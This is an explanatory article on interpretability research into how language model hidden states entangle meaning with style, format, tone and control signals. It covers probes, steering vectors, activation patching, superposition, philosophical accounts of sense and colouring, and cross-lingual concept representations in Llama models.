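# How meaning is mixed with style, format, tone and control in language model representations

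## What do content, style, format, tone and control mean inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Between input and prediction, it represents the text as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. These vectors encode the meaning of the words, but also what language they are in, how formal they are, whether the text is a list or a paragraph, whether the writer sounds annoyed, and what sort of reply is due. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of such networks, often want to detect or change just one of these properties. Someone building a detector for false statements, for example, wants it to respond to what a sentence claims and not to the fact that the sentence is in English. Someone making a chatbot warmer wants to change its tone without changing the facts it gives. The evidence conflicts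 on whether any one property can be separated from the rest, and in particular on whether a model has a component of pure content that does not depend on English.

### From a sentence to the next token

When a user asks a language model "Could you please tell me what the capital of Australia is?", a program called a tokenizer splits the request into tokens (whole words, fragments of words and punctuation marks) and gives each one a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector for each number. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta that is often used in this research, has vectors of 4,096 entries and passes them through 32 layers.

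Each layer does two things at every token position. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, so that the vector at the final "is" can come to hold something about "Australia". A feed-forward network then works on each position by itself. Both add their output to the vector that was already there:

hidden state after a layer = hidden state before it + attention output + feed-forward output

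The running sum is called the residual stream. Its value at one position after one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Every layer reads from the same vector and writes back into it, and the architecture has no separate channels for meaning, politeness and layout.

After the last layer, the hidden state normally goes straight to the output layer, also known as the language modelling head. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) first rebuilds the hidden state as a sum of contributions from concepts. The output layer is a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary, and multiplying it by the hidden state gives one score, or logit, per token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. For the Australian question, the most likely next token may well be "The", as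 in "The capital of Australia is Canberra". So the hidden state at the last position has to determine how the reply begins as well as what it is about. Many studies take their vectors from that position.

### Five tools for reading and changing hidden states

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from hidden states. To build one for politeness, a researcher collects states from polite and curt requests, labels them, and fits weights so that a weighted sum of each state vector's entries separates the two groups. The weights form a vector, so they also serve as a direction for politeness. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information in an accessible form, but not that the model uses it.

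The difference-of-means vector gets a direction without training anything: average the hidden states of examples with the property, average those of examples without it, and subtract. Steering then adds the result to the model's hidden states while it writes. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, use the form

steered state = state + α · v / ‖v‖

where v is the vector, ‖v‖ its length, and α a chosen multiple of the average length of the activations without the property. Whatever else differs on average between the two sets of examples goes into v too. One of their vectors subtracts general instruction-following text from answers to biomedical research questions. Such answers presumably differ from ordinary chat in manner as well as in subject, and the paper's starting point is that vectors of this kind blend semantic and stylistic concepts.

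Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. For example, researchers can run the model on a question about the capital of Australia and on the same question about Peru, copy the hidden state at one position and layer from the Peru run into the Australia run, and check whether the answer becomes Lima. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) show why such interventions are necessary in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts of the form "the conference is between January and March, the same time as between May and", where the correct continuation is July. The hidden state at the last token contained orderly structure for the gap between every pair of months. Removing the part tied to the first and second months cut accuracy sharply around layers 15 to 17, but removing the part tied to the second and third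 had almost no effect, even though it was just as easy to see in the geometry.

With the logit lens, a researcher applies the output layer to a hidden state from the middle of the network, as if it were the final one, and looks at which tokens score highest. This takes little compute and no training. But the result is always a list of vocabulary items, so it can look tied to a particular language even if the hidden state isn't.

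A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), where σ sets most values to zero, and its decoder rebuilds the state as W_dec f(x) + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and researchers hope that each one stands for a single recognisable feature. The dictionary has more entries than the hidden state has dimensions because of superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions to keep them apart. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) contrasts this with the older literature on disentanglement, which generally assumed no more factors than dimensions.

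### One request in four versions

Content is what a text says: whatever a faithful paraphrase or translation is supposed to keep. Style is the manner of wording, format the visible structure, and tone the attitude the text conveys. A control signal is internal information about how to respond, such as the task, the output language, or whether to refuse. Four versions of the Australian request pull these apart, though not perfectly:

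- Polite English: "Could you please tell me what the capital of Australia is?"
- Curt French: "Dis-moi la capitale de l'Australie."
- Multiple choice: "The capital of Australia is (A) Sydney (B) Canberra (C) Perth. Reply with one letter."
- JSON, a notation programs use to exchange data: `{"question": "capital of Australia", "reply_as": {"capital": "string"}}`

| Version | Content | Style | Format | Tone | Control signal |
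|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite English | which city is the capital | indirect question | line of prose | polite | reply in English |
| Curt French | same | bare command, familiar form | line of prose | brusque | reply in French |
| Multiple choice | same, plus a list of candidates | exam wording | lettered options | neutral | reply with a letter |
| JSON | same | keywords, no sentence | named fields | hardly any | reply as JSON |

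Language belongs in more than one column, because the French words are part of the prompt's manner and the expectation of a French reply is a control signal. A prompt can have one without the other, as when someone asks in English for an answer in French. The content column also varies slightly, since only the multiple-choice version mentions Sydney and Perth.

The likely first token of the reply is "The", "La", "B" or an opening brace, depending on the version, so the final hidden states must differ across the four versions even if the model represents the meaning of the question identically in all of them. This effect on the output makes control signals the easiest factor to see from outside the model. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly a model expresses a concept by the probability it gives to tokens that convey that concept, such as "cannot" and "won't"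 for refusal. A model about to refuse the question about Australia might represent Australia just as well as one about to answer.

### Four things that go by the name of entanglement

Two factors are entangled when we cannot read or change one without also reading or changing the other. Researchers use the word for several situations, which need different remedies.

The mildest form of mixing is co-presence, in which one vector carries both factors. Co-presence alone doesn't stop us from reading each factor separately, just as we can read either latitude or longitude from a map reference that contains both.

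*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) calls features "entangled" when their directions are not at right angles, so that an edit along one also moves the state along others. Suppose content lies along (1, 0) and politeness along (1, 1). Measuring a state along (1, 0) then picks up both, while measuring along (1, −1) picks up only content, because that direction is perpendicular to politeness. So the best direction for reading a factor need not be the one that writes it, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the two can be almost perpendicular unless one restricts the lengths of both vectors. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) suggests that related concepts have related directions, in which case some overlap may reflect how the concepts are related, and forcing their directions to be perpendicular could distort both.

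Correlation is a property of the examples. If all the polite requests in a dataset are in English and all the curt ones are in French, a difference-of-means vector for politeness is also a vector for English, however the model represents the two. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) therefore lists correlated concepts and superposition as separate problems. Balancing the examples better helps with correlation but not with superposition. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) stress-tests SAEs and other methods on sentences generated from a grammar that labels each one for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, with adjustable correlation between the labels.

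It is not always clear whether a study has found overlap or correlation. *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) samples many replies to a single prompt and extracts the directions along which their hidden states vary most. In the DeepSeek model it tested, stylistic variation was tightly coupled with structural and syntactic variation in the leading directions. This could be overlap, but it could equally be correlation if the model tends to write formal replies as lists and chatty ones as paragraphs.

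Interaction is the serious case. Here the effect of one factor depends on the value of the other. Write the hidden state for a given content and manner as

h(content, manner) = μ + a(content) + b(manner) + g(content, manner)

where μ is the overall average, a is what a content adds on average across manners, b is what a manner adds on average across contents, and g is whatever remains. The equation always holds, because g absorbs the leftovers. A clean additive split exists only if g is zero.

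Suppose one entry of the hidden state is 5 for the polite question about Australia and 3 for the curt one, and 4 and 2 for the same pair about Peru. Curtness subtracts 2 both times, so the interaction term g is zero. Now change the curt Peru value from 2 to 0. Curtness still subtracts 2 for Australia but now subtracts 4 for Peru. A difference-of-means vector would give the average effect, −3, which is wrong for both countries. A single correct politeness vector can exist under co-presence, overlap or correlation, even if it is hard to find, but not under interaction.

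A standard measure of interaction is the share of explained variance due to the interaction term. When this share is small, simply adding the separate effects is accurate. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) applies this measure to the effects of tasks and tokens. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) similarly separated the effects of words, their grammatical classes and the interaction between the two, using cases such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb. They found an interaction in all six pretrained models, and it grew with depth. The word and class components were nearly perpendicular to each other, but the interaction overlapped with both.

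This is only an analogy, because words and word classes are not the same as content and manner. In a second experiment, Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages, some of which had purely additive structure. On these additive languages, networks with a nonlinear activation function still showed a detectable interaction in 45% of runs, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The interaction was tiny, with a median share of about half a percent in the widest networks. A small g may therefore be a by-product of nonlinear computation rather than a sign that meaning and manner depend on each other in the language.

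Interactions between factors can also carry information the model needs. In the calendar task, the answer depends on all three months jointly, so no sum of separate month effects can represent it. When Arora and colleagues replaced a later-layer hidden state with only its mean and its three-way interaction term, the model did better than with the full state.

### Can meaning be parted from manner at all?

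*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) points out that good disentanglement is impossible if the concepts themselves are inseparable, which would be a problem even if the geometry were perfect. Most experiments assume that concepts are separable. For example, *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* (2025) builds its data by asking a language model to make a sentence more polite "while preserving its original meaning", which assumes that politeness is not part of the meaning.

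The German logician Gottlob Frege gave that presumption its classic form. He separated the sense of a sentence, the thought it expresses, from its colouring, which English-speaking philosophers often call tone. Colouring covers tone as defined above and much of style. Sander (2019), in *Two misconstruals of Frege’s theory of colouring*, reconstructs Frege's test. "This dog howled the whole night" and "This cur howled the whole night" differ only in colouring, because the choice of word does not affect what the speaker asserts, whether it is true, or what follows from it. The active and passive versions of a sentence also express the same thought. Questions are neither true nor false, so the Australian requests need an adapted test, perhaps that two questions have the same content when the same answers are correct. By that test, the polite English and curt French versions have the same content.

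The French version, however, specifies something that English "tell me" leaves open. "Dis-moi" is the familiar form, used with *tu*; to a stranger one would say "Dites-moi", which goes with *vous*. Sander counts *tu* and *vous* as colouring, and argues that a speaker who uses one of them is usually just following a social rule, not communicating anything by it. A translator into French must still choose. *DiaBLa* (2019), a corpus of written English–French dialogues conducted through machine translation, tested a baseline system that had no settled basis for choosing. The system switched to *vous* in 31 of the 80 cases where the previous sentence had *tu*, and French speakers complained about such inconsistency more than about most other faults. They evidently expected a good translation to get this right, even though the choice between *tu* and *vous* is not part of the thought by Frege's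 test.

Belief reports complicate the distinction between sense and tone. Frege held that words with the same sense can replace each other in a report of what someone believes without changing its truth. But a person may believe that dogs are adorable and not believe that curs are, so either "cur" and "dog" differ in sense or the replacement rule fails. Sander leaves the puzzle open and connects it to a dispute over whether two sentences express the same thought whenever they are logically equivalent or only when a thinker would treat them alike. Frege himself thought the distinction depended on the task, writing that "what is essential depends on one's purpose". That seems right for language models too, since a translation system needs the difference between *tu* and *vous* but a fact-checking probe can ignore it.

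The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised a deeper doubt about whether "what a faithful translation keeps" is one thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* separates two claims. The first, indeterminacy of reference, is that one can translate the same foreign sentence as "There's a rabbit" or "There are undetached rabbit parts" and adjust the rest of the translation to match, without changing the import of the whole. Quine thought this could be proved almost trivially. It should worry anyone who labels a direction in a model "rabbit" from behaviour alone, but it leaves sentence-level content intact. The second, holophrastic indeterminacy, is that two equally correct schemes of translation could give the same sentence different overall imports, beyond any difference in style. Quine had no proof of this and came to call it a conjecture. He never denied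 that translation works, and he judged it by whether conversation runs smoothly. By that standard, the working definition of content still holds, but content is relative to the translations and paraphrases that competent speakers accept.

In *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, Seddik and Fard (2026) try to formally define a representation free of wording. They study latent reasoning, in which a model carries out intermediate steps as vectors instead of written text. They assume a function Φ that maps every output to its meaning, and they treat two outputs as equivalent when Φ gives the same result for both. For example, "Yes. 13 is prime because no integer from 2 to 12 divides it" and "Yes, 13 has no divisors other than 1 and itself" are equivalent. A thought representation is valid if it meets two conditions. It must be able to replace the text without changing the probabilities of what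 follows, and two contexts must share a representation exactly when they lead to the same distribution over outputs.

The word "outputs" changes meaning in the second condition. The definition compares finished answers by meaning, regardless of wording, but it compares unanswered questions by the distribution over the actual text of the reply. The polite English and curt French requests must therefore have different representations, because they call for replies in different languages. Under an earlier definition in the same paper, which compares inputs only by the meaning of their answers, the two requests would share a representation if both got the answer Canberra. Both definitions also tie a question's representation to what the model will say, so two questions with quite different content could share a representation if their answers coincided.

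Seddik and Fard prove that a vector is valid if and only if it has four properties, given a finite set of inputs and the strictest reading of each property. The vector must be able to replace the text (causality), discard input the answer does not need (minimality), keep different meanings apart (separability), and stay the same across rewordings while preserving the model's uncertainty between answers (stability). Of six latent reasoning methods, the three without extra training failed all four. Two of the three trained methods passed all but minimality.

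Those passes are weaker evidence about content than they seem. Seddik and Fard assume Φ, which already contains the division between meaning and manner that Frege and Quine leave in dispute. In practice they approximate Φ with similarity scores from a text-embedding model, whose own vectors may well mix the two. The stability test covers only the model's uncertainty between answers. There is no measure yet for sameness across rewordings, the condition closest to content without manner. Every task in the audit was in English.

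## Why does training mix content with everything else?

Under Seddik and Fard's stricter definition, the polite English and curt French requests need different representations because they call for different replies. Pretraining creates the same need in a language model. The penalty for each token of the training text is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so it depends on wording, layout and language as much as on meaning. The limited size of hidden states, the habits of human writers and the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant also contribute to mixing meaning with other features.

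### Predicting the next token takes more than meaning

Suppose a text about unpaid rent has reached the words "the landlord will". A solicitor's letter might continue with "terminate", and a message to a friend with "kick", as in "kick him out". A model that kept only the meaning would have to split its probability between the two. If it gave each of them half, its loss on that word would be log 2, about 0.69, higher than that of a model that also kept the register and could tell which word was coming.

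Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) state this generally in *Transformers learn factored representations*. To predict as well as possible, a model needs exactly the information that the past gives about the future. They call the vector that encodes this information the predictive vector. Two contexts with the same predictive vector lead to the same predictions about all later text, so a French sentence and its English translation can't share one, because they usually continue in different languages.

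Layout is an especially clear example. Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of fixed width, so a model has to count characters to predict the line breaks. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability. A linear probe on the hidden states after the first layer explained 98.5% of the variance in the character count. The average states for different counts formed a twisting curve in a six-dimensional subspace. Deleting that subspace greatly affected predictions only where the next token was a line break, and swapping in the average state for a different count changed where the model broke the line.

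The hidden state in the middle of a sentence carries a character count as well as the planned next word. The count has no bearing on what the text says, but the model needs both to determine whether the word will fit on the line. Gurnee and colleagues found that the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so the hidden state contains both without mixing them.

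Models may represent other layout information less simply. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves for bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers in three open models. They found the curves where the model could compute the quantity from the tokens at hand. Where it had to combine information across positions or extract meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape.

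### More features than dimensions

Text has far more properties worth tracking than the 4,096 dimensions of a hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) used tiny networks to show how training can deal with such a shortage. *Scaling Monosemanticity* traces the idea to earlier work on embeddings, but the toy networks showed it explicitly. Each network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h = Wx, and is trained to restore the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is the direction for one feature.

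The network had two dimensions for representing five features. When the features differed in importance and were active most of the time, it represented only the two most important. When they were equally important and each was active only 5% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions were then 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. So when one feature is active with value 1, a reading along its neighbour's direction gives 0.31 instead of 0. Elhage and colleagues call such false readings interference. A bias of −0.31 followed by the ReLU would remove this one. But if an inactive feature's two neighbours are both active with value 1, its false reading is 0.62, and the bias removes only half of it. Superposition therefore works well only for features that are rarely active together.

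Researchers have since revised this account, because the early toy models mostly used independent features, which real text does not have. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a similar network to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia. Words that tend to occur together received overlapping directions, and this overlap helped the network reconstruct the lists. For example, the presence of "December" helped it correctly reconstruct "Christmas". The effect was strongest when dimensions were scarce or when training penalised large weights. This result offers a mechanism for how overlap can carry meaning, as *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* suggested.

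Elhage and colleagues had already seen a simpler version of this with correlated features. When their networks had enough capacity, they represented such features as perpendicular directions. With less capacity, they placed the directions close together. With even less, they merged two features a and b into a single direction for (a + b)/√2 and dropped the difference. If a large model merged "legal" and "formal" this way, no method could recover the two separately from the hidden state, because it would no longer contain the information that distinguishes them.

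The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, counting features as superposed only if their directions overlap and a specified kind of decoder can still recover each of them. If the decoder is a single linear map that must recover every combination of active features, the number of dimensions it needs grows nearly with the square of the number of features active at once. For methods that search for the sparsest explanation, it grows roughly in proportion to that number. With 20 active features, the linear map needs about 400 dimensions and the sparse methods about 20, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Probes and difference-of-means vectors are linear readouts, so they need the larger number.

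The evidence from large models is less direct, because nobody knows their true features in advance. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. Interference also complicates the study of a model's weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls it a central issue for explaining a model as a whole and not just its behaviour on one prompt.

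Superposition may mix content features with each other more than it mixes content with manner. Language and register are active throughout a passage, so they are unlikely to share dimensions with other features. In the toy networks, when a feature became active more often, the others moved away from it, leaving it more space. Gurnee and colleagues similarly argued, when they deleted the character-count subspace, that a constantly active subspace was less likely to hold other features.

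### Topics come with their own wording

Contracts are usually formal, and recipes usually consist of numbered steps. Because content is correlated with tone and format in ordinary text, a vector meant to represent one property can end up representing another.

Over the whole web, this correlation is weaker than one might expect. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on labels from a large Llama model and sorted 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 topics and 24 formats. Their formats include style, intent and venue, so they cover much of what counts as style here. The normalised mutual information between topic and format was about 0.10, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (each determines the other). Some pairs, such as software development and documentation, were strongly associated, but most were close to independent. Such broad categories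 could hide finer links between subjects and wording. Still, training on all of this text exposes a model to most topics in many formats, which a researcher's few hundred contrasting examples may not do.

In *Style or Content?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a strong link between style and content. They trained RoBERTa-large, a pretrained text encoder, to tell which of two English Bible translations a passage came from. In one condition, the two translations supplied different passages, so the classifier could identify the translation from the subject alone. It scored 94.9% on new data arranged the same way, but 55.3%, close to chance, on passages that appeared in both translations. A classifier trained on shared passages scored between 86% and 89% however the test data were arranged.

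Liu and colleagues then tried to match each passage's internal vector to the vector for the same passage in another translation. This succeeded more than 70% of the time when the classifier had trained on different passages from each translation, and less than 10% when it had trained on the same passages from each. Pretraining had put content into the vectors, and further training removed most of it only when content didn't help identify the style. The experiment used an encoder trained for one narrow task, so it doesn't show that a general-purpose model would discard content the same way.

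Authorship attribution and essay scoring have the same problem. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) describes systems that identify writers by their favourite topics instead of their style. *Content vs. Form* (2026) finds that, in student essays, measures of style and embeddings meant to capture content hold much of the same information about the score. Content and style may be correlated in the essays, but the embeddings also encode features of wording, and we can't tell from the overlap how much each contributes to it.

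### Instruction tuning links subjects to reply habits

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained model further on example requests and replies. Developers often follow it with training on preferences between replies. Both stages can link a kind of content to a fixed form, in both requests and replies.

On the request side, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia, using a different grammatical pattern for each kind of fact. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of facts correctly in the pattern it had learned for them, but only 40% in a pattern learned for another kind. Replacing key words with their opposites made almost no difference if the familiar pattern stayed the same. In their best-known example, a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence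 of parts of speech as "Where is Paris located?". In the systematic test, however, models usually failed to give the expected answer to such nonsense, and the largest model gave it only 13% of the time.

Shaib and colleagues built the link between pattern and subject into their data, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary models. On a public task about the sentiment of tweets, OLMo-2-7B's score fell from 85% to 48% when the sentence pattern came from another task. Llama-4-Maverick lost only three points when judging whether one sentence follows from another.

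In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added trivial bans such as "Do not use any commas" to 40 requests for explanations, advice and analysis. Across seven instruction-tuned models, replies became 14% to 48% less comprehensive. In three models checked in detail, the restricted replies kept only about half of the original factual claims. When the models answered freely first and then rewrote the answer under the ban, they kept 59% to 96% of its length, so they were capable of fuller replies. The corresponding base models, which have had no instruction tuning, showed no consistent loss.

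Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the length of the reply from the hidden states of the prompt. The probes explained between 51% and 94% of the variance in instruction-tuned models and none in base models. After instruction tuning, the representation of a question also carries information about how long the answer will be, and a ban on commas can change how much the answer says. Part of the difference between the models may arise because base models often continue a question without properly answering it, so the length of what they write may have little to do with the question.

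The habits vary between models. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared 13 models with human writers. Twelve used more numbered lists than the humans did, and the average across models was about 20 times the human rate. Hedging was 83% more common. But base models also differed widely from human text, and in *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), instruction tuning reduced Llama 3.1 8B's use of markdown formatting from 28 instances to 5 over ten essays. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that the stylistic difference between the base and tuned versions of GPT-3.5-turbo depended on genre. Tuning changed the style of some kinds of text more than others, which is a form of interaction, at least in the output.

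Refusal is a similar habit, attached to harmful subjects. Hiramatsu and colleagues built a difference-of-means vector for unsafe text, which also captured a control signal. Some of its components made the model reject requests, and removing them changed the model's behaviour.

### A worked example with two factors

A small calculation shows how correlation and interaction affect a difference-of-means vector. Let the hidden state be

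h = c·u + s·v

where c is +1 for a legal text and −1 for a recipe, and s is +1 for formal wording and −1 for casual wording. The directions u and v are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 3, so a change of style moves the state three times as far as a change of content. Half the texts are legal, half are formal, and the correlation between c and s is 0.8. This means that 90% of the legal texts are formal and 90% of the recipes are casual.

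Among the legal texts, the average of s is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so their mean state is u + 0.8v. For the recipes it is −u − 0.8v. The difference of means for content is therefore

d = 2u + 1.6v

The length of d is √(2² + 4.8²) = 5.2. Its cosine with u is 2/5.2, about 0.38, and its cosine with v is 4.8/5.2, about 0.92, so the "legal" vector mostly points towards formality. Adding it to a casual recipe changes the content completely, from −u to +u, but also moves the style 80% of the way from casual to formal.

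The direction d is even worse as a detector. Measuring a state along d gives 2c + 14.4s, and the sign of that sum depends only on s. The detector would identify legal texts correctly 90% of the time in the original data but 50% of the time in balanced data. This is much like the Bible classifier, with style and content reversed. The error comes entirely from the choice of examples, because u and v are perpendicular. If half the legal texts and half the recipes are formal, the average of s is zero in both groups, the v term disappears, and the difference of means is 2u.

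Now add an interaction, with w perpendicular to both u and v:

h = c·u + s·v + c·s·w

Keep the style fixed and change the content from −1 to +1. The first term changes by 2u, the second stays the same, and the third changes by 2s·w. The content difference is

2u + 2s·w

which is 2u + 2w for formal texts and 2u − 2w for casual ones. If w has length 1, these two vectors are at right angles to each other. Balanced data average them to 2u, which is wrong for both, and nothing in that average reveals the problem. Adding 2u to a casual recipe gives u − v + w, whereas a real casual legal text has u − v − w. No single content vector exists, even in balanced data. One can still read content by measuring along u, which gives c for every text, so the interaction in this example spoils writing more than reading.

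Real vectors are at least as sensitive to the choice of examples. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces* that you can build a vector for positive sentiment by comparing "This film is wonderful" with a criticism, such as "This film is awful", or with a statement that gives no opinion, such as "This film lasts two hours". They also found useful variation outside the line between the means of the two sets of examples, though some of it may reflect topic or wording.

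*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat and found that steering was more reliable when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed the same way. In the calculation above, with w of length 1, each such difference has a cosine of only 0.71 with the average. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction approximates the behaviour poorly. This is consistent with an interaction, but pairs that differ in irrelevant ways would also make the differences less aligned.

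### Why a model might keep factors apart

Training also favors representing factors such as topic, register and language separately. Suppose a model has to handle 1,000 topics in 20 registers and 50 languages. A separate direction for every combination would take a million directions, but one for each topic, register and language would take only 1,070. Sharing topic directions across languages would also let the model learn a fact from English text and use it in a French reply.

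The linear representation hypothesis states the geometric side of this idea. In the version that Prieto and colleagues give, a hidden state is approximately a weighted sum of fixed directions:

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)·w₁ + ρ₂(x)·w₂ + … + ρ_d(x)·w_d

Each ρ measures an interpretable property of the text x, such as whether it is in French, and each w is the direction for that property. Elhage and colleagues argue that this is the natural format for neural networks because most of their computation is linear.

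The linear representation hypothesis is weaker than it seems, because it allows directions to overlap and doesn't specify which properties have one. For example, if c is content and s is style, the state c·u + s·v + c·s·w satisfies the hypothesis as long as we count "content times style" as a third property, even though the state has no single content vector. Elhage and colleagues make the general point that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

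Shai and colleagues provide stronger evidence for separation. They trained small transformers on sequences generated by five hidden processes running in parallel. Each token stood for one combination of the five outputs, but the model received only an arbitrary number between 0 and 431. A representation of every joint state would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while one that tracked each process separately would need only 5 × 2 = 10. In the trained model, 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variance, compared with 135 for a joint representation. The five processes occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. A wider model, with room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results, so a shortage of space can't fully explain the separation.

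In another experiment, the model separated the factors even though they were correlated, with each process depending on the ones before it. Separation loses no information as long as the factors are conditionally independent, which here means that once the model has seen the tokens, it can update its estimate of each factor without reference to the others. When topic and style are correlated, a researcher's averages might therefore mix them even if the model keeps them separate.

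Ordinary words can break conditional independence. After "the party", a text may be a contract in formal language or a casual account of a birthday. A model that stored only "50% legal" and "50% formal" would lose the link between the two, and would give a casual contract a probability of 25%. Shai and colleagues broke conditional independence in a different way, by replacing some tokens at random. Their models still settled on about ten dimensions at first. When there was a lot of noise, the models later added dimensions, which recovered the lost information but made the separation less clean.

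These models had only four layers and an artificial vocabulary, so the result shows what next-token training can favour but not what happened in any large model. Houghton and colleagues found interactions between words and their grammatical classes, which suggests that separation in pretrained models is incomplete. If saving capacity drives separation, separating content from language should help most, because most of what a model learns about the world is true in every language.

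## Do models represent the same meaning alike in different languages?

Large models seem to share meaning across languages, as we would expect if they need to save capacity. In their middle layers, a text and its translation have similar hidden states, and researchers can transfer a concept from a prompt in one language to a prompt in another, where the model uses it. It is much less clear that the shared states contain only meaning.

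### English words inside Chinese prompts

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2, an older open model from Meta, a short list of French words with their Chinese translations. The list ended with "fleur" and an opening quotation mark where the Chinese word should go. The correct continuation is 花 ("flower"), so the task involves no English. They applied the logit lens to the hidden state at the last token after every layer. They used only words that are a single token in both Chinese and English, so they could read the probabilities of 花 and "flower" directly.

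In the first half of the network, neither "flower" nor the Chinese word 花 had any noticeable probability. The probability of "flower" rose sharply around the middle layer, and 花 overtook it only near the end. The same thing happened when the model had to fill in a missing word in a Chinese sentence, which involves no translation. One possible explanation is that the model translates everything into English, works on it there, and translates the result back. This would fit Llama-2's training text, which is about 90% English and only 0.13% Chinese.

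Wendler and colleagues argue for a different reading, based on how much of the hidden state points towards the vocabulary at all. Taking each token's row in the output layer as its vector, they define the "token energy" E of a hidden state h by

E(h)² = average of cos²(h, token vector) over all tokens ÷ average of cos²(token vector, token vector) over all pairs

When E is 1, the hidden state is as closely aligned with the vocabulary as a typical token vector. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, E stayed at about 0.2 until layer 70 and then rose to 0.3. So while the logit lens was returning "flower", most of the hidden state lay in directions that the logit lens cannot detect.

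From this they proposed that the model works in three stages, which most later work has taken as its starting point. In input space (layers 1 to 40 of the largest model), the model assembles tokens into words and larger units. In concept space (layers 41 to 70), the hidden state represents an idea that words in several languages could express, and the English word lies nearest to it. In output space (layers 71 to 80), the model chooses a word in the required language. On this account, "flower" is the closest label for a concept, and the model never translates into English. Researchers still dispute how English the concepts themselves are.

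Wendler and colleagues say that the hidden states in concept space carry information about the context and the target language as well as the concept, which is one reason their token energy is so low. The logit lens only reads hidden states, so testing whether the model uses a shared concept requires changing them.

### Moving BOOK into a prompt about LEMON

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching on Llama 2 7B, whose 32 layers they number from 0 to 31. In their source prompt, the task is to translate the German word for book, *Buch*, into Italian. In their target prompt, the task is to translate the French word for lemon, *citron*, into Chinese. Both prompts begin with five example translations. Without patching, the model completes the target prompt with 柠檬, Chinese for lemon.

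They first copied the hidden state at the last token of the source prompt into the last token of the target prompt, one layer at a time. Then they copied the state at the last token of *Buch* onto the last token of *citron*, at a chosen layer and every layer after it.

| Position patched | Layers | Answer | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt, one layer | 0–11 | 柠檬 (lemon, Chinese) | nothing |
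| End of prompt, one layer | 12–16 | *limone* (lemon, Italian) | language |
| End of prompt, one layer | 17–31 | *libro* (book, Italian) | language and concept |
| Word to translate, from this layer on | 0–15 | 书 (book, Chinese) | concept |

The model produces its answer at the last position of the prompt, using information it has moved there from earlier positions. Before layer 12, the state at that position contains nothing specific to either translation, so replacing it has no effect. By layer 12, it contains the output language, and the copied state makes the model answer in Italian. The state doesn't yet contain the concept. Later layers get that from the target prompt, where the word is still *citron*, so the model outputs *limone*. From about layer 17, the copied state contains the concept too.

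Patching the word itself instead changes the concept and keeps the output language. The end of the target prompt still specifies Chinese, but the later layers now get the word to translate from the patched state for *Buch*. This stops working after layer 15, presumably because the final position already has the information it needs by then. The signal for the output language and the concept therefore arrive at different layers from different places, so researchers can change either one alone.

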